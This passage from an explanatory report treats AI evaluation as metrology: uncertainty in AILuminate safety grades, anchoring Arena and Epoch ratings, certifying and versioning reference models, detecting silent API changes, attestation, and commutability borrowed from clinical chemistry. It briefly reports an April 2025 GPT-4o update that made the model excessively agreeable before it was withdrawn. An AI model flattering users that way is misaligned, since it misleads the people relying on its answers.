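If a system has 0.8% violations and the reference has 1.0%, the ratio is 0.8 and the system is graded "Good". Suppose safer small models come out a year later and the reference rate falls to 0.5%. Even if the system still has 0.8% violations, its ratio rises to 1.6 and its grade drops to "Fair".

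The new grade is useful to a buyer choosing between this year's products, because better alternatives now exist. It would mislead a regulator who wanted to know whether the product had become more dangerous. Publishing the system's own violation rate, the reference model's rate and the date alongside the grade would serve both.

A safer reference also makes the ratio less precise, because the reference rate then rests on fewer violations. If the system has *a* violations and the reference has *b*, and both are a small share of all responses, a rough 95% range for the ratio runs from *S*\*/*k* to *S*\* × *k*, where

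*k* = e<sup>1.96√(1/*a* + 1/*b*)</sup>

The table applies this to a test of 12,000 prompts.

| System and reference rates | Violations | Ratio | 95% range | Grades in the range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8% and 1.0% | 96 and 120 | 0.80 | 0.61 to 1.05 | Good |
| 0.8% and 0.5% | 96 and 60 | 1.60 | 1.16 to 2.21 | Good, Fair |
| 0.16% and 0.1% | 19 and 12 | 1.58 | 0.77 to 3.26 | Good, Fair, Poor |

The system's new grade of "Fair" in the example above is uncertain because, with a reference at 0.1%, a ratio of about 1.6 could correspond to any of three grades.

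Grades for single hazards are even less certain. If MLCommons divided its prompts evenly, each hazard would have 1,000 prompts. Rates of 0.8% and 1.0% would then mean eight and ten violations, and the uncertainty range for their ratio would run from 0.32 to 2.03, which covers grades from "Very Good" to "Fair". A reference with a true rate of 0.1% would have no violations in about 37% of such tests, leaving the ratio undefined.

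These ranges may be slightly too wide in one respect, because the system and the reference answer the same prompts. But they leave out the judge's mistakes, which Ghosh and colleagues consider the largest source of error. Those mistakes alone can make a result span several grades.

The bands also stop working when the reference model gets very safe. Once its rate falls to 0.2%, a system needs a rate of 0.1% or less for "Very Good", but that rate already earns "Excellent", so no system can be graded "Very Good". MLCommons would then need a larger test or different bands.

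### Anchoring a rating to one model

Some qualities, such as how helpful a response is, are easier to compare than to count. On the website Arena, formerly Chatbot Arena, users put a question to two unnamed models and vote for the better response. Arena turns the votes into ratings with the Bradley–Terry model, which assumes that the chance of one model beating another depends only on the difference between their ratings. On the scale that chess players and many chatbot leaderboards use,

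P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10<sup>(*R*<sub>B</sub> − *R*<sub>A</sub>)/400</sup>)

where *R*<sub>A</sub> and *R*<sub>B</sub> are the ratings. A lead of 100 points means that A should win about 64% of the time, and a lead of 400 means about 91%. In LMSYS's *Chatbot Arena* (2023), an announcement from the group that started the site, two versions of GPT-3.5 had ratings of 1112 and 1106. The formula gives the higher-rated one a 50.9% chance of winning, which is almost a coin toss.

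The same announcement explained why the site moved from Elo to Bradley–Terry. Elo, the chess rating system, updates ratings after every game, so its results depend on the order in which the votes arrive. LMArena's *Arena-Rank*, the code behind the later leaderboards, still uses Bradley–Terry.

The formula uses only the differences between ratings, so adding 500 points to every rating would not change any prediction. To get definite numbers, somebody has to fix one model's rating. Arena has used Mixtral 8x7B, an open-weight model from the French company Mistral, as the anchor, with its rating fixed at 1114. Mixtral's margin of error on the leaderboard is then zero by definition, as the old metal kilogram's was, and the uncertainty in comparisons with Mixtral appears in the other models' margins. Choosing another anchor would shift every rating by the same amount without changing the ranking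 or the gaps between models.

The choice of anchor matters much more when the anchor takes part in every comparison. To save money, benchmarks such as Arena-Hard and AlpacaEval have a language model judge each model against a single anchor instead of against every other model. *Mediocrity is the key for LLM as a Judge Anchor Selection* (Don-Yehiya, Yehudai and colleagues, 2026) tested how much the anchor affects the ranking. Five judges compared every pair of 22 models on each of Arena-Hard's 750 prompts, and the paper checked how well each model would have done as the only anchor.

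Models in the middle of the ranking made the best anchors, and those at the top and bottom made the worst. With DeepSeek-V3 as the judge, the ranking anchored on Gemma 3 27B ordered only about five of the 231 model pairs differently from the full comparison. The ranking anchored on o3, the strongest model, ordered about 21 differently.

o3 beat every other model on roughly 500 of Arena-Hard's 750 prompts, so those results can't be used to rank the other models against each other. Don-Yehiya and colleagues calculated that reliably separating two models takes 617 informative comparisons, meaning ones that distinguish the two, when one model wins 55% of them. Getting that many takes 1,372 prompts with o3 as the anchor and 1,012 with o3 Mini, the most informative anchor, and Arena-Hard has too few for either.

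A reference model that is suitable now will become a poor one as models improve. Once nearly every new model beats it on nearly every prompt, their win rates will all be close to 100%, making it hard to tell which new model is best.

### Joining benchmarks through shared models

Ratios and ratings compare models that took the same test or competed in the same pool. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, put models on a common scale even if they never took the same test. The method assumes that each model *m* has a single capability *C<sub>m</sub>*, and that each benchmark *b* has a difficulty *D<sub>b</sub>* and a slope *α<sub>b</sub>*:

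score(*m*, *b*) = σ(*α<sub>b</sub>*(*C<sub>m</sub>* − *D<sub>b</sub>*))

The function σ(*x*) = 1/(1 + e<sup>−*x*</sup>) turns any number into a score between 0 and 100%. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty scores 50%. When the slope is steep, a small gain in capability raises the score a lot.

In a simple case, both slopes are known to be 1 and an old benchmark has difficulty 0. Model A scores 73% on it and model B scores 88%, so their capabilities are about 1 and 2. On a new, harder benchmark, B scores 50%, so the new benchmark's difficulty is 2. Model C takes only the new benchmark and scores 73%, so its capability is 3. A and C have no test in common, but C is two units ahead, and the formula predicts that A would score about 27% on the new benchmark.

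Model B serves as the reference here because it is the only link between the two tests. Without it, each benchmark's results would form a separate scale with its own zero. The new benchmark's slope would normally be unknown, and linking the tests would then require at least two shared models. Ho and colleagues used 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, and left out any model with results on three or fewer benchmarks.

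Even with many shared models, the data don't determine a unique set of capabilities, difficulties and slopes. Adding the same amount to every capability and difficulty leaves all the predicted scores unchanged. So does dividing every capability and difficulty by 10 and multiplying every slope by 10. Ho and colleagues therefore fixed the scale by giving the WinoGrande benchmark a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. A model with a capability of 0 should then score 50% on WinoGrande, and a model with a capability of 1 should score 73%. On this scale, the March 2023 version of GPT-4 is at 1.60 and GPT-5, at its high reasoning setting, is at 2.65.

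A score of 2.65 means little to most people, so Ho and colleagues suggest measuring scores against the gap between two familiar models. On that scale, o1-mini is about half a "GPT-4-to-GPT-5 jump" above GPT-4. Epoch AI, the research organisation where several of the researchers work, also uses two models to set the scale of its Epoch Capabilities Index, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. Geochemists fix their hydrogen scale in much the same way, using two water samples. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* lists GPT-5 at exactly 150.00 with no range, and Claude Opus 4.5 at 149.93 with a range from 146.57 to 152.57.

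An anchor needs a precise description. A comment from Epoch under *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* assigns 150 to GPT-5 at medium reasoning, but the later table assigns it to GPT-5 at high reasoning. Ho and colleagues also list two releases named Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from June and October 2024, with capabilities of 1.81 and 1.97. Using one instead of the other as the anchor would stretch or shrink the whole index.

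The method's main weakness is that it reduces ability to a single number. Claude models, for example, did better than the formula predicted on a coding benchmark and worse on one that involves images. A regulator worried about one dangerous skill would do better to combine only benchmarks that test it. Many of the scores also came from outside sources that tested models with different prompts and software, so the scale is subject to the kinds of disagreement that the government institutes found in their joint tests.

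Dong and colleagues set a separate scale for each task. A baseline solution scores 0 and a strong reference solution scores 1, and both are frozen and dated. If the task is to speed up a program and the reference makes it four times as fast, an agent that makes it twice as fast scores log 2 / log 4 = 0.5, and one that makes it 16 times as fast scores 2. Scores are capped at 3 so that no single task dominates the average. The evaluator times the baseline and the reference again on the machine that runs the agent's program, so a slow machine slows all three and the effect largely cancels out.

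They also tested whether a few models could link two versions of a benchmark. They split ALE-Bench, a set of 40 programming contests, into an old half and a harder new half. Re-running three reference agents linked the halves almost as accurately as re-running every old model, with a difference of one to three points.

### When the anchor disappears or new models arrive

| Scale | What fixes it | If the anchor is withdrawn | If new models arrive |
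|---|---|---|---|
| AILuminate grades | The worse result of the two safest small open models | Anyone who kept the weights can still run them | One safer small model can lower other systems' grades |
| Arena ratings | One model's rating | Its old votes still count, but it gets no new ones | The anchor's rating stays put, and others may shift |
| Arena-Hard and AlpacaEval | One model's responses | Saved responses still work until the prompts change | Old win rates stay the same, but the anchor may become too weak |
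| Epoch Capabilities Index | Two models' values | Old scores still count, but nobody can run the models on new benchmarks | Other values may shift slightly, even for models with no new results |

After an anchor model is withdrawn, comparisons with it gradually become less certain. Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026) notes that the site can't collect new votes for withdrawn models, but still uses their old votes to help estimate the strength of the models they were compared with. A new model that was never compared directly with the anchor can be compared with it only through other models, and each intermediate comparison adds uncertainty. The old votes may also reflect different conditions. In May 2026 Arena began counting votes from a new kind of session, with longer and harder prompts, and warned that scores might shift slightly.

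Scales based on the average of all the models being compared are less stable, because an unchanged model's score can fall when better models are added. To prevent this, Arena tied the scores on its leaderboard for AI agents to a set of established models in November 2026, according to Releasebot's *Arena AI Release Notes* (2026), a copy of the site's announcements. Percentiles have a similar weakness. When Dong and colleagues scored agents by their percentile among the models tested, adding or removing models reversed the order of up to a third of the pairs.

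An open-weight model is therefore a better anchor than a closed one. Arena could run Mixtral again if it wanted fresh votes, but Epoch can test its two anchors on a new benchmark only while their owners keep them available.

None of these scales needs published training data. Epoch's anchors don't even have public weights, and the developers of Gemma, Llama, Phi and Mixtral released the weights without the full training data. An early OLMo was the only model in AILuminate's English results with a fully public training record. It was also the only model graded "Poor", so it could not have served as the reference.

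## What would traceability, stability and versioning require?

A traceable AI score would require a documented chain of calibrations linking the target model's corrected score to a certified score on a reference model. Both ends of this chain can change. The software used to run the reference model becomes outdated, the model's published training data may disappear, and a company can change a closed target model without changing its name.

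### From the certificate to the result

The chain starts with a responsible body, which picks a reference model, freezes the software and settings for the test, and certifies a score. An evaluator then runs the reference in the same way and compares the reading with the certificate. If they differ, the evaluator works out a correction and applies it to the target's score. A certificate might look like this, with invented figures:

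| Entry | Sample content |
|---|---|
| Identifier | Reference Model A, issue 1 |
| Files | Weights, tokenizer and chat template, each with its hash |
| Property | Share of 1,000 listed maths problems answered correctly |
| Procedure | Prompts, temperature, length limit and grading program, in a file with its own hash |
| Software and hardware | Serving software, with its hash; 32-bit numbers; two named processor types |
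| Assigned value | 62.0% |
| Standard uncertainty | 0.6 points |
| Basis | Ten runs in each of three laboratories |
| Smallest valid reading | Average of four runs |
| Measured | March 2027 |
| Expires | March 2029 |
| Revision history | None |

The tokenizer splits text into tokens, and the chat template adds the markers that separate the user's words from the model's. Changing either can alter the model's answers even if the weights stay the same, so the certificate has to cover both. The four-run minimum serves the same purpose as the minimum sample size for a NIST material.

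Most of the uncertainty in the assigned value comes from differences between laboratories. If the three laboratories' averages have a standard deviation of 1.0 point, the standard uncertainty of the overall average is 1.0/√3, or about 0.6 points. Adding laboratories would reduce this uncertainty, but adding runs in the same three would hardly change it.

Now suppose an evaluator gets 59.0% on the reference and 71.0% on the target.

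| Link in the chain | Figure | Standard uncertainty (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Assigned value of the reference | 62.0% | 0.6 |
| Evaluator's reading of the reference | 59.0% | 0.5 |
| Correction | +3.0 points | 0.8 |
| Evaluator's reading of the target | 71.0% | 0.5 |
| Corrected result for the target | 74.0% | 0.9 |

Independent errors partly cancel, so their uncertainties combine as the square root of the sum of their squares:

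*u* = √(0.6² + 0.5² + 0.5²) ≈ 0.9

The target's score is therefore 74.0%, plus or minus about 1.9 points at 95% confidence. The uncorrected score had a margin of only 1.0 point but was about three points too low. The three errors are roughly independent here because the certificate covers a fixed list of problems. An estimate for maths problems in general would also have to include the error from the choice of problems, which affects all three readings at once.

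The arithmetic also assumes that whatever lowered the reference model's score by three points lowered the target's by three points too, which will often be false. In the government institutes' 2024 pilot, adding Singapore's initial 6.5-point shortfall on GSM8K to every model's score would have raised a score of 95% to 101.5%. One cause of the shortfall was a limit on response length, which lowers a model's score more if it writes longer responses.

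Beauchamp and colleagues advise laboratories to find and remove a bias rather than correct for it, because a correction rests on assumptions that add uncertainty and complicate the traceability chain. This advice suits AI evaluators particularly well, since they can usually read the responses and see what went wrong. After fixing the fault, they can rerun the reference model and, if its score now agrees with the certified value, report the target model's score without a correction.

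A traceability chain can branch when a result has several inputs. A note to JCGM's *metrological traceability* entry says that each input should itself be traceable, and that the effort spent tracing it should match its influence on the result. If another AI model grades the responses, that judge is an input, so the evaluator would need a frozen copy of it and a documented comparison of its grades with human ones. Another note requires the description of the reference to include when it was used, which matters if the certificate later changes.

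Downloading a certified model would not by itself make an evaluator's scores traceable. Under NIST's policy, as Beauchamp and colleagues describe it, whoever reports a result must document the procedure, the uncertainties and the calibration chain, and whoever relies on the result must judge whether the claim of traceability is valid.

Few published AI scores come with enough detail for anyone to make that judgement. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) collected about 102,000 results for 5,816 models. For 96.5% of the combinations of model, benchmark and metric, the published record lacked at least one basic setting needed to repeat the test, such as the temperature or the prompt format. Sources also used different names for what may or may not be the same model, such as "gpt-4", "gpt-4-0613" and "OpenAI GPT-4". For 98.2% of the pairs of model and benchmark, only one organisation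 had reported a result, so it could not be checked against anyone else's.

### Files outlast the machines that run them

A weights file stays the same, but developers update the software that runs it, and manufacturers stop supporting old processors.

The evidence on this kind of ageing is indirect. In *Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity*, Leshin, Shah and colleagues (2026) hosted models themselves and took a "fingerprint" every hour by sending 800 short requests from a fixed set of prompts and converting the answers into lists of numbers. A statistical test compared each new fingerprint with the first. When the researchers moved a model from one serving program, vLLM, to another, Transformers, the next fingerprint registered a change, although the model was the same. They compared two programs rather than two versions of one, and a detectable change in the text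 need not change a benchmark score. Still, the result suggests that a certifying body should not assume a software update is harmless.

The body can slow the ageing by packaging the serving program with all the libraries it uses. The package will still depend on drivers and processors outside it, so the reference will eventually have to move to a new set-up. The body should test the new set-up while the old one still works, because once the old one stops working, nobody can tell whether a different score comes from the move.

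The expiry date gives the body a deadline for this work. NIST estimates how long a material's values will stay valid from stability tests and experience with similar materials, and extends the date if the evidence supports it. According to Beauchamp and colleagues, NIST does not notify customers of an extension, so they have to look up the current certificate. An AI evaluator's software could do this automatically before every run.

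### A retrained model is a new specimen

If someone lost the weights of a fully documented model, retraining the model from its recipe would not recover them. Rounding differences alone usually prevent an exact copy, and changing the random seed has a much larger effect.

*PolyPythias* tested how much the seed matters by training Pythia models of five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters, with ten seeds each. Runs of the same size mostly ended with similar accuracy but differed in which questions they got right. The paper measured agreement between runs with Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for identical answers and 0 for agreement no better than chance. On two sets of science questions, kappa ended at about 0.5. If each question has four equally popular options, that means two runs choose the same option on about five questions in eight.

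Two of the ten runs at the largest size also went wrong. Their training loss spiked, and their final accuracy was more than two standard deviations from the average for that size. Someone who retrained a lost reference model only once could have ended up with a run like these. The experiment covers only small models, so the rate of bad runs may be quite different for large ones.

A retrained model therefore needs its own certificate, just as a new batch of oyster tissue does. Even if it also scored 62.0%, an evaluator could not compare its answers question by question with the old record. Retraining is less of a problem for audits of training data. All ten seeds of a given size were trained on the same documents, so the correct answer to "was this book in the data?" is the same for each. An auditor could use the ten models to check whether a detector's error rate depends on chance differences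 between training runs.

### When the training data disappears

Pythia's dataset, the Pile, included Books3, a collection of nearly 200,000 books copied from a pirate website. In the summer of 2023 the Rights Alliance, a Danish anti-piracy group, used takedown notices to remove copies of the Pile from the internet. Users responded by circulating versions without those books.

Removing the books did not change the Pythia models' weights, so a certified benchmark score for them would still have been valid, but it damaged the record of training data that auditors use as an answer key. An auditor who mistook a cleaned version for the full training set would count every removed book as one that Pythia had never seen. If a detector correctly flagged one of those books, the auditor would record a false alarm. Part of the record survives because the PolyPythias team released the shuffled training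 data for its runs as tokens.

In December 2023 the Stanford Internet Observatory reported that LAION-5B, a dataset of more than five billion captioned images for training image models, included links to more than 1,000 confirmed images of child sexual abuse. LAION, the German non-profit that had published the dataset, withdrew it and in August 2024 released a cleaned version with 2,236 links removed. The original was also hard to preserve because it contained web addresses rather than the images themselves, so parts of it were lost whenever a website closed.

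A reference model's maker cannot promise that all its training data will stay public forever, because illegal images should stay removed and courts may order the removal of other material. The maker could publish a hash of every document at the start, log each later removal, and give a restricted copy to a trusted institution if the law allows. To check whether a removed book was in the training data, an auditor who owned the book could compute its hash and look it up in the list. This works only if the auditor's copy and the training copy are identical, because changing even a comma gives a different hash. To find inexact matches, the auditor would have to ask the institution to search its copy.

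### Which changes need a new identifier?

A certificate is useful only if its identifier always refers to the same thing. Ristea and Mavroudis (2026), in *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations*, describe how software developers handle this with Git, a widely used version-tracking system. Git computes an identifier for each saved state of a project from its contents, so the identifier cannot come to refer to anything else. Developers can also attach a tag such as "version 2", which stays in place unless someone moves it, or use a branch name, which is designed to move to the latest work.

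A model's everyday name gives no more protection than a tag, so a certificate should always pair the name with a hash. The certifying body would also need rules about which changes matter. The following would be reasonable:

| Change | Response |
|---|---|
| Weights, tokenizer or chat template, including any compression | New reference with a new identifier and assigned value |
| Questions, prompts, length limit or grading rule | Same reference, but a new procedure with its own assigned value |
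| Serving software or processor type | Side-by-side test; a new assigned value if the scores differ |
| Better estimate of the same score | Revised certificate with a new revision number |
| Later expiry date or corrected typing error | Entry in the revision history |
| Documents removed from the public training data | New version of the training record, with a list of removals |

The second row is the easiest to overlook. One model might have a dozen certified values, each for a different procedure, and withdrawing one value would leave the others valid.

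The World Health Organization (WHO) has for decades replaced reference materials while keeping the units they define the same. It defines International Units for substances such as hormones, vaccines and clotting factors, whose biological activity chemists cannot determine by weighing. The reference for each unit is a batch of sealed ampoules. When stocks run low, laboratories in several countries test a candidate batch alongside the current one, and WHO assigns the new batch a value that keeps the unit the same size. If the old ampoules contain 100 units each and the new ones are 1.2 times as active, each new ampoule contains 120 units. WHO sets no expiry date for these standards, which remain valid until it withdraws or amends them.

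A body that certified AI models could likewise have several laboratories run the old and new references under the same procedure before the switch. Model files don't run out, so the reason to switch would instead be that the old model had become too weak to be informative, which makes the handover harder. Beauchamp and colleagues note that when NIST transfers values from one steel to its replacement, the two usually differ by no more than about 10% in the property being measured. A new model that scored 90% where the old one scored 62% would be a much less reliable match, and the gap might depend on the prompt. It would be safer to introduce the new model early, while the two still overlap in ability.

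Each handover adds some uncertainty. If every one adds an independent error of 0.5 points, a series of nine adds 0.5 × √9 = 1.5 points. WHO cannot avoid this once the first batch has gone. With models, the body can compare each new reference directly with the first one for as long as the first one still runs, so the errors need not build up. (AILuminate's reference rates, by contrast, are supposed to change as small models get safer.)

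The Genome in a Bottle project, led by NIST, is a closer precedent for audits. NIST sells DNA from a few well-studied people, and the project publishes a list of the genetic variants in each sample. Laboratories sequence the DNA and compare their findings with the list. The DNA stays the same, but the project revises the list as sequencing improves. For one sample, a version that the project described in 2022 added difficult regions, raising coverage of the reference genome outside the sex chromosomes from 85% to 92%. When the researchers checked one set of sequencing results against the new list, they found eight times as many missed variants as with the old list.

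The sequencing results had not become worse. An AI auditor would face the same situation if someone built a better search index of a reference model's training data and found copies of a text that earlier searches had missed. A detector's published error rate therefore needs two version numbers, one for the model and one for the training record.

**Recalling a faulty reference.** When NIST doubts a certified value, it puts the material "on restriction" and stops selling it until new measurements resolve the doubt. If the value is wrong, NIST notifies the buyers. Nobody can halt distribution of a public model this way, because many people already have copies. The certifying body would instead have to withdraw the certificate through a public register that evaluators check.

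Deleting the files of a recalled reference model would be a mistake. Ristea and Mavroudis note that when a programmer removed a small package called left-pad from a software registry in 2016, thousands of other programs that relied on it failed to build. Evaluators would also need the files to find out which of their results the model had affected.

How much work a recall causes depends on the fault:

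- If the assigned value should have been 60.5% instead of 62.0%, the evaluator in the earlier example can recalculate the target's score as 71.0 + (60.5 − 59.0) = 72.5%. No model has to run again, provided the evaluator kept the raw readings.
- If the certified file contained the wrong checkpoint, the body has to decide which file the certificate was meant to cover, and some evaluators may have to repeat their readings.
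- If the training record is wrong, as it very probably was for one Pythia model, the benchmark scores stand. But any detector error rates that auditors calculated from the record are unreliable.

Evaluation Cards has a field for marking a model or benchmark as maintained, deprecated or superseded, but developers do not have to fill it in.

### Which system did the evaluator test?

A regulator cannot use even a perfect reference to identify the system that produced the target's score. If the target has open weights, the evaluator can record a hash of the weights. A closed model is available only as a service, and outsiders can learn little from the service's name about what is running behind it.

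Ristea and Mavroudis define when a reference to such a service is stable. An identifier, such as a model's name, leads to a configuration, which includes the weights, hidden instructions, filters, serving software and hardware. The reference is stable for a given period, place and group of users if it leads to the same configuration every time, and unstable if it leads to materially different ones.

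A safety claim that depends on an unstable reference is "unbound" in their terms. It may be true of the system the evaluator tested, but nobody can find that system again. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o excessively agreeable, and withdrew it within four days. The name stayed "GPT-4o" throughout, so researchers who had tested the model shortly before could not tell whether their findings still applied.

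OpenAI also offers dated model names, which researchers widely treat as fixed versions. Ristea and Mavroudis tested this assumption using the system fingerprint, a label that OpenAI returned with each response and described as identifying the backend configuration. Between 11 March and 10 May 2026, they collected 69,600 labels, 11,600 for each of six model names. They sent identical requests in batches of 100 from one account, with temperature zero and a fixed seed.

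| Model name | Different fingerprints | Share of the most common one |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-4o-2024-05-13 | 37 | 18.8% |
| gpt-4o-2024-11-20 | 77 | 14.8% |
| gpt-4o-2024-08-06 | 129 | 10.2% |
| gpt-4.1-2025-04-14 | 163 | 8.4% |
| gpt-4o (undated) | 137 | 10.4% |
| gpt-4.1 (undated) | 223 | 7.2% |

The labels carry some information. The undated gpt-4o shared 121 fingerprints with the August 2024 version, which fits OpenAI's statement that the undated name pointed to that version. The other two dated versions of GPT-4o shared no fingerprints with any other name.

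A changed fingerprint means that OpenAI's label for the backend changed. Because the requests were identical, the cause was on OpenAI's side, but the weights and the answers may have stayed the same. OpenAI has not published exactly what the label covers, and a large service may run one model on many kinds of machine. The study therefore shows that the fingerprint cannot identify a model version, but not that the oldest version of GPT-4o existed in 37 materially different forms. An unchanged fingerprint would also be weak evidence that the model stayed the same, because OpenAI alone decides which changes alter the fingerprint. OpenAI has since marked the field as deprecated, and its newer interface omits it.

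### Watching behaviour from outside

Outsiders can look for changes in a service's behavior instead of relying on its labels. For *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025), Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues sent the letter "x" to 189 services every hour for more than four months. They recorded the probabilities each model gave to its possible next tokens, and flagged a change if the averages shifted sharply. In laboratory tests, the method could detect a single step of fine-tuning. Monitoring one service would cost about 14 cents a year.

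Chauvin and colleagues found 37 suspected changes, none of them on OpenAI's 19 services. Those services included the August 2024 version of GPT-4o, for which Ristea and Mavroudis later counted 129 fingerprints. The two studies cover different periods, so they do not strictly conflict, but they make it plausible that many fingerprint changes have little effect on behaviour. However, Chauvin and colleagues set a high threshold to avoid false alarms, and a one-letter prompt could miss a change that affected only dangerous requests.

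Of the 37 suspected changes, 34 affected open-weight models, partly because most of the services sampled hosted such models. The result still suggests that a reference model run through a commercial host may change. Two hosts declined to give details of the changes, and one of them said it makes changes regularly.

Only 23% of the services that Chauvin and colleagues could reach through a popular gateway reveal token probabilities. A later method, from Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026), in *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, needs only the text. It uses prompts for which two next tokens are almost exactly tied. At temperature *T*, if the first token's score exceeds the second's by *d*, the model chooses the first with probability

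*P* = 1 / (1 + e<sup>−*d*/*T*</sup>)

With an exact tie, *P* is 50%. Suppose a small change to the model gives the first token a lead of 0.01. At a temperature of 1, *P* barely moves from 50%, but at a temperature of 0.01 it jumps to 73%, which a few dozen requests can reveal. To find prompts with near-ties, the monitor sends random prompts three times each at the lowest temperature and keeps those that give more than one answer. For most of the services tested, this took fewer than 1,500 requests.

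None of these methods can identify what changed. Leshin and colleagues' monitor flagged the host Parasail in December 2025, and Parasail confirmed that it had moved to another hardware provider after a machine failed. Some services also vary too much for a "change" to be meaningful. DeepInfra's service for the open-weight model Kimi K2 set off an alert at nearly every check in November 2025, while the service run by the model's developer set off none.

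### Proof from inside the service

Attestation is a stronger method, but the provider has to cooperate. The provider runs the model in a protected part of a processor that even the machine's operating system cannot read or alter. The processor computes a hash of the software and data loaded there and signs it with a key that traces back to the manufacturer. If that hash includes the weights and settings, and each response is signed too, an evaluator could verify that a response came from a particular configuration without seeing the weights.

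*Attestable Audits* (2025) proposes running whole benchmarks this way, so that a regulator can trust the result while the company keeps its model secret and the auditor keeps the questions secret. However, *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) notes that the evidence is only as reliable as the protected hardware, the manufacturer's signing system, and the list of approved hashes, which must be kept up to date.

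| | Attestation | Behavioural fingerprinting |
|---|---|---|
| Who must act | The provider | Any outsider |
| What it can show | Which configuration produced a response | Whether responses differ from earlier ones |
| Main weakness | Depends on the hardware maker and on honest set-up | Cannot prove that two systems are the same |
| If the provider hides a change | Reveals it, unless the provider controls the whole attestation system | May miss it if the provider recognises the test prompts |
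| Availability | Little commercial support | Usable now |

*Beyond Training* (2026) reports that neither Google's Vertex AI nor Amazon's Bedrock, two large services for running models, offers attested responses to customers. Cryptographic proofs that don't need special hardware are slower still. According to Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, one such system takes several minutes to produce a proof for a 13-billion-parameter model.

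Ristea and Mavroudis recommend attestation for regulatory decisions and behavioural fingerprinting for continuous monitoring. To make cheating harder, they suggest keeping some test prompts secret and replacing them regularly. If a service looks stable on the public prompts but changes on the secret ones, the provider may have tuned it to pass the public test.

Even with attestation, a regulator would have to judge which changes matter. A service with 163 backend configurations would produce 163 different attestation reports, and the regulator could not tell from a single combined hash whether they differed in the weights or only in the type of processor. Separate hashes for the weights, the hidden instructions, the serving software and the hardware would let the regulator ignore harmless differences and demand a new test when the weights change.

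Until providers offer this, an evaluator of a closed model can record the dates, account, region and any label the service returns, and take a behavioural fingerprint before and after the test. If the fingerprints differ, the score may combine results from two systems, and the evaluator should repeat the test.

Running a reference model on the evaluator's own machines helps to explain later changes in a target model's score. If the target's score falls from 71% in March to 66% in June while the reference model's score stays at 59%, the questions and the grader are unlikely to be the cause. The cause is probably in the service that hosts the target or in the evaluator's connection to it.

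## Do results on an open model carry over to frontier models?

An evaluator can test a reference model perfectly and still learn little about a frontier model (one of the most capable models available). A correction or error rate measured on the reference model applies to the frontier model only if both respond to the evaluator's methods in the same way. Medical laboratories have the same problem with blood samples and have developed a test for it. For AI, the evidence so far is discouraging, because fully documented models are much weaker than frontier models and error rates often fail to carry over even between small models.

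### When a correction makes results worse

Doctors monitor transplant patients for cytomegalovirus and often start treatment when the amount of virus in the blood passes a threshold. WHO issues a freeze-dried preparation of the virus with a stated concentration. Laboratories dilute it and use it to calibrate their tests, so that results from different tests are comparable.

*Commutability of Cytomegalovirus WHO International Standard in Different Matrices* (Jones, Webb and colleagues, 2016) compared this standard with samples from 20 patients, diluting both the standard and the samples in plasma and in whole blood. The patients' samples gave about the same reading either way, but the test found only about 40% as much virus in the WHO standard in whole blood as in plasma (a drop of about 0.4 on a logarithmic scale).

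A laboratory that calibrated its test on the whole-blood version would multiply every patient's result by about 2.5 to correct for a loss that affects only the standard. A patient with 1,000 units per millilitre would appear to have 2,500 and might get unnecessary drugs. Abbott, which makes the test, calibrated it on the plasma version instead.

In metrological terms, the standard was not commutable in whole blood, because it did not behave like patients' samples. Linsinger, Auclair and Deprez (2025) stress in *Commutability study on three CRMs evaluating their suitability for calibration, trueness verification* that commutability always concerns a particular pair of measurement procedures. A reference that is suitable for one pair can be misleading for another.

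A documented calibration chain does not prevent this kind of error. In an example from Miller's *Understanding and Implementing Commutability* (2019), a reference with a 15% bias turns a patient's correct result of 64.3 into 73.9, even though every link in the chain is in order. Miller partly blames a 1998 EU directive that required traceability to recognised references without specifying that they had to be suitable. A rule that required AI evaluators only to calibrate against a certified model could have the same effect.

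Calibrating on a commutable reference can bring different procedures' results closer together. *Assessment of WHO 07/202 reference material and human serum pools for commutability* reports that a reference for a protein in blood serum passed the commutability test for all six procedures in the study. Before calibration, the procedures' results for a single patient's sample differed by 1.6 to 8.1 milligrams per litre. After the manufacturers calibrated on the reference, the results differed by 0.5 to 2.0 milligrams per litre.

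A shared reference can't reconcile two methods that measure different things. *The feasibility of harmonizing gluten ELISA measurements* describes recalibrating food tests on a shared reference. Agreement on the samples rose from 0% to 83% for one pair of tests whose results were closely correlated, but fell from 78% to 28% for a weakly correlated pair. A shared reference probably wouldn't bring two AI "deception" tests into agreement either if they rank models in quite different orders.

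### How to test for commutability

JCTLM's *Commutability of certified reference materials* (2018), a summary of recommendations from an international working group, describes a test based on the "difference in bias". Adapted to AI, it would work as follows:

1. The certifying body decides how large a discrepancy it can accept.
2. It scores a set of ordinary models with two procedures, A and B, and finds the average difference between them.
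3. It scores the reference model with both procedures and finds the difference again.
4. It subtracts the ordinary difference from the reference's difference, and works out the uncertainty.

In symbols,

*D* = (*B*<sub>ref</sub> − *A*<sub>ref</sub>) − average of (*B<sub>i</sub>* − *A<sub>i</sub>*)

where *i* runs over the ordinary models. If *u*<sub>ref</sub> and *u*<sub>ord</sub> are the standard uncertainties of the two differences, the margin on *D* at about 95% confidence is 2√(*u*<sub>ref</sub>² + *u*<sub>ord</sub>²). The reference is commutable if *D* and its whole margin lie within the acceptable limits, and non-commutable if they lie wholly outside. Otherwise the result is inconclusive.

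Suppose a human panel (grader A) and a language model (grader B) mark the same responses, with these invented results:

| Model | Grader A | Grader B | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary model 1 | 42 | 46 | 4 |
| Ordinary model 2 | 51 | 57 | 6 |
| Ordinary model 3 | 58 | 63 | 5 |
| Ordinary model 4 | 66 | 70 | 4 |
| Ordinary model 5 | 73 | 79 | 6 |
| Reference model | 60 | 80 | 20 |

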